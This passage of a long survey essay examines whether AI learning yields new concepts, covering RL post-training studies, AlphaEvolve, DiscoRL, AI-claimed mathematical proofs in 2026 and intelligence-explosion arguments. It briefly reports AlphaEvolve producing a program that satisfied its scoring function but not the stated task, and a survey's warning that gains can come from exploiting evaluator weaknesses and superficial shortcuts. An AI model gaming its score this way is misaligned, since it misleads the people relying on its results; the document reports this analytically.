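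Longer training may help too. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 project that ran reinforcement learning for longer and reported new abilities on puzzles where its base model had done badly. The 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes ProRL's results as mixed, since performance kept improving on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

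### Evidence from 2026

Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, based on a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights. The model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The drop in pass@64 is small support for such a general claim, since on a test of 30 problems it would mean solving 19 instead of 20.

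*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that, on competition problems, a trained model almost always began its answer with "Alright", and that making the base model begin with that one word recovered 35% of the improvement from training. So a good part of the improvement came from starting the answer in the right way, not from a new method. But making the base model favour its more probable answers did not consistently reproduce the improvement, so sharpening in that narrow sense can't be the full explanation.

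Studies of models' internal activity also reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were essentially absent early in training and clearly present by the end. Both could be right, since an unchanged representation of errors doesn't rule out new features elsewhere.

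The model's earlier training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when a model had already been trained on correct solutions to the training questions. When reinforcement learning started directly from a pretrained model without that training, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The results probably differed because the first model had less left to discover.

The most informative study is *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), because the researchers knew exactly what their model had seen in pretraining. They taught a transformer simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then rewarded it only for correct final results. The transformer first became more reliable at the individual steps, then began to merge several steps into one valid shortcut, which it reused on other problems. These shortcuts resemble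 the functions in DreamCoder's library, except that nobody had programmed the transformer to look for them.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, training it to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts it learned also worked on a type of circuit for which training had never required them.

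Reinforcement learning can combine skills a model already has into procedures that it didn't have in any usable form, but ordinary training on familiar problems often only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. None of these studies has shown a model changing the framework in which it states its problems, and DELTA's near-zero scores on transformational problems suggest that this is much harder than combining skills.

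### AlphaEvolve

A system can also learn by trial without changing a language model's weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, stores what it finds as a collection of programs. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) describes the method, which starts with a program and a scoring function that people supply.

1. AlphaEvolve shows a language model some of the best programs so far.
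2. The model proposes changes to the code.
3. The scoring function runs the new programs and gives each one a score.
4. The best programs join the collection and serve as starting points for the next round.

The language model is useful because it was trained on a lot of code and can propose sensible changes to a program, whereas most random changes would break the program. The model provides the variation in Campbell's scheme, and the scoring function does the selection.

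AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. Each entry of the result is a sum of products, so multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications. Some of these are avoidable. A simpler example is multiplying the complex numbers a + bi and c + di, where i² = −1. The usual way takes four multiplications (ac, bd, ad and bc), but three are enough:

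p = ac, q = bd, r = (a + b)(c + d)

(a + bi)(c + di) = (p − q) + (r − p − q)i

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a similar trick for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 matrix of smaller blocks and using the trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), 49 remained the record for general number systems until AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

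Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because the entries of the 4×4 matrix can themselves be matrices. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of this take 48⁶ ≈ 12.2 billion multiplications instead of 49⁶ ≈ 13.8 billion. In general, the number for N rows grows as N^2.792 instead of N^2.807. (Mathematicians already knew methods with lower exponents, but those are too cumbersome for matrices of any practical size.)

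This method is a rule in the broad sense, since it can be used to multiply any two such matrices, including ones nobody has tried. It was new to people as well as to the program. AlphaEvolve found it indirectly, by improving a program that searches for such methods. Anyone can check the result by expanding the algebra, so it doesn't matter that a statistical model proposed the code.

DeepMind's researchers chose the problem and the score, and the form of the answer was familiar. A method of this kind is a list of products of sums, as in the example above, so finding one with 48 products is composition and required no new mathematical concept.

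Others soon built on the result, which relied on complex numbers. These take more work to multiply than ordinary numbers. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a method that avoids them and still takes 48 multiplications. The same paper converted AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix, which takes 63 multiplications instead of the usual 84, into a version that needs only ordinary fractions.

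The 2026 work on Zarankiewicz numbers used OpenEvolve, a free program modelled on AlphaEvolve. The problem is to put as many 1s as possible in a grid of 0s and 1s without creating a forbidden pattern. In a 3×3 grid, for example, the rows 110, 101 and 011 contain six 1s, and no two rows have 1s in the same two columns. Here too, a computer can check an answer almost instantly, but finding a good one is hard.

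According to the lecture notes, DeepMind's team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. One of the team's experiments, described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), shows how closely the results follow the score. The prompt specified a construction that works for every whole number n, but the scoring function tested only perfect squares, such as 4, 9 and 16. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all the squares, but sometimes its program did not identify the underlying principle. That program's answers for other numbers were only sometimes the best, so the rule it had found satisfied the scoring function but not the prompt.

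### A machine-made learning rule

While AlphaEvolve searches for programs that solve particular problems, DiscoRL, also from Google DeepMind, searches for a better way to learn. In reinforcement learning, people have normally designed the update rule, which determines how an agent changes after it acts and receives a reward. Many of these rules rely on a value function, an estimate of how much reward the agent will collect in future. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could discover alternatives to basic ideas such as the value function.

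*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two training loops. In the inner loop, many agents learn to play games. Each agent chooses actions and also makes predictions whose meaning the researchers leave open. A separate network provides the update rule, which determines how each agent changes its choices and predictions. In the outer loop, the training program adjusts this network so that agents that follow its rule earn more reward.

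The rule it found scored higher on Atari, a standard collection of old video games, than the rules people had designed. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score as 13.86, an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The rule was developed on those same games, so its success on other collections, such as ProcGen and NetHack, is better evidence that it is general. A second version, developed on a wider range of games, did better still.

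The agents' open-ended predictions had also become useful. Oh and colleagues found that they reflected large rewards coming soon and how uncertain the agent's later choices would be. Nobody had told the system to track these quantities, so this is closer to adding a concept than anything in AlphaEvolve's matrix result. As with AI-Newton, though, the researchers had provided a place for new quantities and an incentive to keep useful ones.

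Here too, people set the search space by deciding what information the update rule could use and what it could change, and they set the score by picking the games and taking the reward from them. They also designed the outer loop, which DiscoRL didn't replace. DiscoRL is therefore a real example of AI improving how AI learns, but not of a system that does so repeatedly by itself. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of such rules in future.

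### The need for a verifier

All these systems depend on a check that is independent of their own evaluations. Go has rules that determine the winner, mathematics problems have known answers, code has test cases, and video games have scores. Without such a check, a system can still produce any number of new proposals, but it has no basis for choosing which ones to keep.

A check that only recognises complete success may not be enough, as the Manufactoria experiment showed. A laboratory could easily tell whether a drug had cured a disease, but if every candidate failed, that test would not show which one to improve. Sun and colleagues suggest that proof checkers, simulations and detailed marking schemes could provide partial credit outside programming. Each would have to reward real progress, or the system would learn to score well without making any.

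The 2026 survey warns that when a reward depends more on the model's own judgements, apparent gains may come from weaknesses in the evaluator. It also cites evidence that models trained this way on optimisation problems can improve by learning superficial shortcuts, and that the reasoning they learn helps much less with general questions than with problems that have a checkable answer. In the survey's scheme, getting beyond human supervision also requires systems that find their own tasks, but people chose the tasks in most of these experiments.

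Scientists also need to test their ideas, and they often have to wait for the results. AlphaZero could finish a game in seconds, while a clinical trial can take years. An AI system that proposes experiments would face the same delay unless a simulation could replace the experiments, and a simulation contains only the laws that people already know or have guessed.

The hardest case for this method is a change of framework, because the new framework may not score better on predictions alone, as with the theories of Copernicus and Einstein.

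## Discoveries made by AI systems in mathematics and science

Mathematics has an unusually good verifier in Lean, a programming language in which people or machines can write out a proof so completely that a small program can check every step. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic used Lean to support claims about famous open problems including, by late November, the Riemann hypothesis.

A year earlier, such claims were much less reliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had actually found published solutions that the person who maintains the problem list had missed. Lean wouldn't have caught this mistake, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is new.

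### Known methods in new places

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős that was still open. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured a limit on how fast the maximum number of such pairs grows with n, and the model showed that it can grow faster. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was impressed by the result, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

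In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a nearly 250-page selection of results on long-standing problems. According to Scientific American, specialists who read the paper complained that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent mathematical papers without properly citing them.

*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by the computer scientist Henry Yuen, describes a similar mixture of old and new. The problem concerns two players who share entangled particles and play many copies of a game at once. In 2016 Yuen proved that their chance of winning every copy falls at least polynomially, for example as 1/n for n copies. He left open whether it falls exponentially, for example as 0.9ⁿ. With 100 copies, the first formula gives 1% and the second about 0.003%. OpenAI's proof of the exponential version starts where his paper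 stopped. He thinks it gets further by using tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably knew between them.

If Yuen is right, the result is composition, the second of the four degrees of novelty. Even so, nobody had proved the theorem before, and Yuen had made little progress on it a month earlier with GPT-5.5, an older model.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Let u be the velocity at each place and time, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units, the main equation is

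∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left-hand side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right-hand side adds up what accelerates it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million to anyone who settled whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this blowup. A smooth flow has derivatives of every order, with no jumps or corners.

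The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, and C and D are that a fluid can stop being smooth for some smooth starting flow and smooth force. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force makes it form a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite.

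A force makes blowup easy to arrange if the force doesn't have to be smooth. We can pick any flow that preserves the fluid's volume, including one that blows up, and solve the equation for the force that would produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Usually this force becomes infinite too, so the difficulty is finding a flow whose infinite terms cancel. A much simpler equation, du/dt = u² + f, has the same difficulty. All three choices of u below become infinite at t = 1.

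| Chosen u | Force needed | At t = 0 | At t = 0.9 | At t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/(1 − t) | −2/(1 − t)² | −2 | −200 | −20,000 |
| 1/(1 − t) + 1 | −2/(1 − t) − 1 | −3 | −21 | −201 |
| 1/(1 − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the last choice, du/dt and u² both grow without limit but cancel exactly, so no force is needed. The second choice has the right main part plus a small error, so it still needs a force that becomes infinite, though more slowly.

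Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa came up with the strategy of using the force, f. Most experts left f out of the equation because they assumed it made no difference to blowup, according to Scientific American. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how the pair built a flow from infinitely many layers, an "infinite cascade" in which no single layer blows up but the total does. The total force was not smooth, although the force for each layer was.

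Adding waves shows how this can happen. Waves with heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a sum that never exceeds 1. But if their frequencies are 4, 16, 64 and so on, their steepest slopes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the sum has no definite slope anywhere. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's force for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, was smoother than this sum. According to the notes to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), it had a first derivative, but the result did not provide a second.

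OpenAI's construction removes this last roughness. Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote part of the proof in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* so that other mathematicians could follow it. They claim no original contribution. The construction has three main stages.

1. Start with a vortex that is symmetric about an axis and keeps roughly the same shape as it shrinks.
2. Add a series of smaller corrections. The force still needed then has two parts. One vanishes faster than any power of the remaining time, 1 − t, so it causes no trouble at the moment of blowup. The other is still too large.
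3. Add rapidly oscillating pulses to the flow to cancel the large part.

Pulses can do this because the equation contains the velocity multiplied by itself. A rapid wave such as sin(1000x) averages to zero, but its square averages to 1/2. So the pulses hardly change the average flow, but they carry momentum that can balance what is left over.

*Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), the companion paper on the pulses, cites earlier work on waves in shearing flows and Terence Tao's proof of blowup for a simplified version of the equations. So the question came from the Clay Institute, the decision to exploit the force came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and several ingredients came from the literature. The agents put together a construction that met a condition nobody had met before. This composition was very difficult, but it didn't change the framework,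 since the equations and the standard of proof were already in use.

C and D don't settle whether a fluid can blow up without any force. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) shows that flows sharing certain properties with OpenAI's stay regular if the force is analytic. An analytic force is more restricted than a smooth one, because its values near one point determine it everywhere. Zero force is analytic, so this type of vortex probably can't settle the unforced question.

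In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) used OpenAI's proof to construct, near every smooth solution, another solution that starts with the same velocity but blows up. Lei and Ren call OpenAI's original work a major advance.

### Who deserves the credit

The agents had a lot of help from OpenAI's researchers. After hearing a rumour on 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, the researchers set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave statements A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. After about 100 agents had found a blowup for the Euler equations without any force, the researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000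 agents and finished about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean.

The rumour turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent about a year extending Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method with the help of several AI models. By 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, and they published just before OpenAI did. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that, by his account, he was told the model did not look up user data but got no answer about training. He also says that OpenAI proposed a paper without Alpöge's name, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denies this.

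OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It considers it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. If the model had learned from the pair's drafts, its proof would be weaker evidence that it could find such an approach by itself. But the drafts can't have contained the whole answer, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

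Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Tao warned that even a rumour about someone's research can now set off a huge AI effort to finish it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification and attribution.

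### The exponential time hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 that most computer scientists believed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n switches meets every condition in a list. A typical condition is "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 5 is on". Trying all the settings can take 2ⁿ attempts. Better methods existed, but the hypothesis holds that the worst-case time must still grow exponentially, like cⁿ for some c above 1.

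If the time grows as 1.3ⁿ, going from 100 switches to 400 raises the number of steps from about 2.5 × 10¹¹ to about 4 × 10⁴⁵. A subexponential method's running time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c greater than 1. A method that took 2^√n steps would go from 1,024 steps to about a million over the same range. (This formula is only an illustration, not the speed of the new method.) According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm counts all the solutions in subexponential time, rather than only deciding whether one exists.

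Within hours, Anthropic announced a disproof too. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* describes the two proofs as nearly identical and reports that both companies' models found them on 16 October. Both companies checked their proofs in Lean. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are reviewing the work with Ryan Williams of MIT. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, they warned against taking their participation as certification. The experts had not given a verdict by 7 November, when *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared. By 22 November, Siggy's *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) had given readers outside the field a rough outline of the argument.

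If the disproof holds, it is a good counterexample to Felin and Holweg's claim that AI can't go against the existing evidence. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 published papers relied on the hypothesis. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, expects about 50 of his own to become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. The models had presumably been trained on many such papers and still produced a disproof. Williams had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, though, and told AFP that he felt vindicated.

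Impagliazzo was less cheerful, telling AFP in an interview The Standard published as *Shock, vindication, regret* that a person who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself. Yuen likewise found OpenAI's record of its model's reasoning interesting but opaque, so a complete proof can still leave people unsure what the new idea was.

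### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a standard formula, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657 the error of this formula is less than

√x × ln x / 8π

For one million, this is about 550, compared with an actual error of 130.

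On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified both that the proof is correct and that its Lean statement matches the hypothesis. They used several independent checking programs, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. The statement needs its own check because a correct proof of a slightly different statement would not settle the hypothesis.

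Alpöge's letter contains the best account of where the ideas came from. According to thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, which quotes it at length, the proof descends from an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument proves a similar statement in a setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. To show that there are few points of a certain kind, he builds a polynomial that is zero at each of them several times over, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If there are N points and each is a zero m times, then

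N × m ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m

With D = 100 and m = 5, there can be at most 20 points. The bound is strong because m is large. But testing for a repeated zero requires taking a derivative, and whole numbers have no derivatives in the ordinary sense, so mathematicians lacked a good substitute for m.

Alpöge writes that he guided the work from a simplified setting to the right one for the real problem. This led him and Claude to consider chains of theta lifts. A theta lift is a known technique for turning one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain imitates some of the effect of a repeated zero. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the first million numbers. Alpöge says this was one of tens of such suggestions, and that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

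The substitute for repeated zeros is the best candidate for a new concept in these cases. It let Alpöge and Claude use an argument in a setting where people couldn't use it before. A strict reader could still call it composition, as with Thomson's electron, because theta lifts and Stepanov's argument already existed. The evidence about who contributed what comes from a single participant, who works for the company that made the model. He admits that he published before he had mastered the mathematics surrounding the proof.

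Other AI-generated results may have contributed to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, and Alpöge's timeline of the steps towards his proof starts with an OpenAI result announced that day, on a "Stepanov determinant". According to GeekWeek, the manuscripts were hard to read, and they should not be counted as 722 discoveries until specialists have worked out which are correct, new and important. But if one of them did contribute to the proof, it proved useful within six weeks.

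Few people expected the proof so soon. Thezvi quotes Tao as saying, 35 days before the announcement, that proving the hypothesis would require something beyond current AI, perhaps by 2050.

### Several problems, one set of tools

A tool that solves several problems is more clearly a new concept than one that solves only one. DreamCoder used a similar test to choose the functions for its library, and some results from late November may pass it.

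On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, implies that no method can compute the permanent of a large matrix nearly as efficiently as the determinant. For a 2×2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have far more terms for larger matrices, but a computer can still find the determinant quickly because the minus signs allow shortcuts.

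The next day OpenAI released nine more papers, including one about multiplying matrices. OpenAI claims that the work for matrices with N rows can grow as slowly as N^2.25, compared with N^2.792 for AlphaEvolve's method, and that no method can do better in the model of computation the paper uses. For 4,096 rows, N^2.25 is about 134 million, roughly a ninetieth of N^2.792. These formulas leave out constant factors, which could make the new method useless in practice.

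Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results use the same ideas from the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers with any number of dimensions), and infers that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving separate problems. This is plausible, but mathematicians have studied the geometry of tensors for decades, and they will have to read the proofs to find out how much of what the results share is new.

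The table gives the latest reported status of the main claims.

| Claim | Announced | Checking by computer | Review by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force | 8 September, OpenAI | Lean | Mathematicians have rewritten and extended it |
| Exponential time hypothesis is false | 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean | No verdict by 7 November |
| Certain quantum field theories exist in four dimensions | 26 October, OpenAI | None reported | Physicist David Gross leads the review; full text not public at the announcement |
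| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November, Alpöge with Claude | Lean and several independent checkers | Two Lean organisations certified statement and proof |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean; Anthropic's also passed three outside checkers | No full review on public record |
| Exponent for matrix multiplication is 2.25 | 24 November, OpenAI | Main claims in Lean | None reported |

None of these results changes the framework in which mathematicians work. A proof that Lean accepts follows from axioms that people already accept, and it answers a question that people could already state. A model can introduce a new concept by defining it in Lean. Lean makes proofs that use the concept easier to trust, but it can't check whether the concept is a good one. Mathematicians usually find that out over years, as they see what else the concept explains.

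Mathematicians can see that their work is changing without settling whether machine learning can form new rules. Aaronson writes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this is pretty clearly the last year that research in mathematics and theoretical computer science will be done in the familiar style.

### Ideas that no program can check

Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A model can suggest why a disease spreads or why a policy fails, but someone has to judge whether the suggestion is worth testing. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) put such suggestions to the people best placed to judge them.

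Researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's question and background, and a filter removed passages that revealed the paper's hypothesis. Then 26 models proposed hypotheses. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and two were agents that could search the web. Each scientist received five proposals about their own paper and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. The 6,749 scientists who responded returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

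The chat models tended to propose similar ideas. For a paper on why night-shift workers have more heart disease, for example, models from several companies might all suggest disturbed sleep. The reasoning models covered a wider range of ideas, and differed from one another as well as from people. Bao and colleagues found no robust way to say whether the reasoning models were more or less varied than people. The first half of their paper's title, about failing to diverge, therefore fits the chat models much better than the reasoning models.

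The second half concerns null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect. In the invented example, the null hypothesis would be that night work makes no difference to heart disease. People rarely proposed such hypotheses, and every model, including the agents with web access, proposed them even less often. Bao and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists seldom publish negative results, so few appear in the training data.

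The study measured what models proposed when nobody asked for a null hypothesis, so it shows a bias rather than an inability to deny a claim. In mathematics, AI systems have disproved the unit-distance conjecture and apparently the exponential time hypothesis. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's researchers gave some agents the positive version of the problem and others the negative version, so the agents didn't have to think of the denial themselves. A laboratory could do the same by always asking for both the positive and the negative version of a hypothesis.

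The scientists' preferences also make the ratings hard to use as a measure of originality. Each extra point they gave an idea for probability was associated with 0.31 points more willingness to adopt it, compared with 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas as less novel. A proposal as strange as Einstein's in 1915 might well have scored badly therefore.

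Language models were poor substitutes for the scientists as judges, with none of the three tested correlating above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any of the qualities. Bao and colleagues then trained a small model on the ratings. In biology, it was right 69% of the time about which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel. For comparison, different reviewers of the same conference papers agree on which of two is better about 61% of the time. So a machine can learn current taste to some extent. Taste is a weak verifier, though, because scientists rate highly what they already find plausible.

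Similar ideas also limit the benefit of running many copies of a model. If each study's result is the truth plus a shared bias plus its own random error, averaging 100 studies divides the typical random error by ten but leaves the shared bias unchanged. OpenAI seems to have had a similar concern when it encouraged its groups of agents to try diverse approaches. When two companies' models find nearly the same proof on the same day, it may be because the models search in much the same way or because they started from the same recent results.

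The study's models are from 2025 or earlier, and they only proposed ideas. They couldn't run experiments and revise their ideas when one failed. The results are therefore a fair criticism of asking a chatbot for a hypothesis, but they provide little evidence about an AI system with a laboratory.

### The problems nobody hears about

Companies choose which results to announce. When OpenAI published its ten advances in August, Willison noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Ten solutions from 10,000 attempts would be far less impressive than ten from ten, because the model would usually fail and the problems it solved might have been easier than they looked.

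According to the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, using about 300 billion output tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. It reported solving only Navier–Stokes and the Euler problem. These results don't give a fair success rate, because OpenAI moved agents away from the other problems as soon as Navier–Stokes looked promising. Company representatives said a similar effort would have cost a customer about $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

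A better test fixes the problems in advance, so that anyone can count the failures as well as the successes. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that outside mathematicians set ten research problems in February 2026, in a challenge called First Proof, and that OpenAI ran a model on all of them. AGMAI, an independent panel of mathematicians based at the Institute for Advanced Study, has asked companies to publish how they chose their problems. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that AGMAI also advised companies not to pick the experts who see results first, and that a day later OpenAI picked the experts who first saw its result on the exponential time hypothesis.

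The Riemann hypothesis can't be dismissed as a selected success, because people had named it as a goal long before any machine could attempt it. Selecting successes makes a model look more reliable than it is, but a single correct proof is enough to show that the model can reach a result. Selection matters more when judging how far the record extends to other fields, because all the strongest cases are in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where checking is fast and takes little effort.

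## Whether a rapid takeoff needs new rules

In AI research, as in mathematics, a program can often test quickly whether a change has helped. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason AI systems may take over AI research before most other work. Each generation of AI could then help build a better one. Critics such as Neumann expect this process to stop when it needs a kind of idea that no existing system can produce.

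### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of the argument for rapid self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. His argument has three steps.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
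3. Those machines could design still better ones, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

In an earlier version of the takeoff argument, Good (1962) imagined starting with a less capable machine. It would have the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton", and people would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

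In the 1966 version of his argument, Good defines the machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity, which includes coming up with new concepts and frameworks. His argument is about what would happen after someone built such a machine, so it doesn't answer critics who say that machine learning can't produce one. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, Good himself gave machines the advantage in routine calculation and people the advantage in imagination.

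The third step also has a gap, because each machine can be better than the last without any of them becoming much better than the first. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, then 2.5%, and so on. However many generations follow, no machine will be more than about 21% better than the first. If every generation improves by 10% instead, the machine after 100 generations will be almost 14,000 times as good. The argument needs a reason to expect that the improvements won't shrink.

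### Neumann's curves

Neumann expects the gains from self-improvement to shrink. In *AI and the Structure of Reasoning*, he says that technologies follow an S-shaped curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as the technology reaches its limits. Deductive AI followed one such curve, and inductive AI is on another. A system that rewrites its own code can move further along its curve, but only Invention can start the next one.

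He thinks the jump is impossible because one kind of inference can't produce a wider kind. That claim has serious faults, but the curve argument could still hold without it, because starting a new curve may be much harder than moving along an old one.

But Neumann's own example shows that not every new curve requires a new kind of reasoning. He treats Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a single long curve, and adds that the technologies behind it had S-curves of their own. Engineers kept the long curve going by changing techniques, without needing a new form of inference each time. AI systems that could make changes of this size could also make a lot of progress. Neumann's argument would then apply only to the largest jumps, such as the one from hand-written rules to learning from data.

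Neumann also suggested in 2023 that inductive AI was already starting to plateau. *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* cites Sam Altman's remark that the era of ever-larger models was ending, and a claim that faster chips could bring little more progress. He also noted that the first curve had lasted about 30 years and that the second was then about 30 years old, though he admitted that this meant little by itself.

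By one measure, AI progress sped up in the period when Neumann expected it to slow. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's finding that this time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days from 2023, or growth of about 3.6-fold a year compared with about sevenfold.

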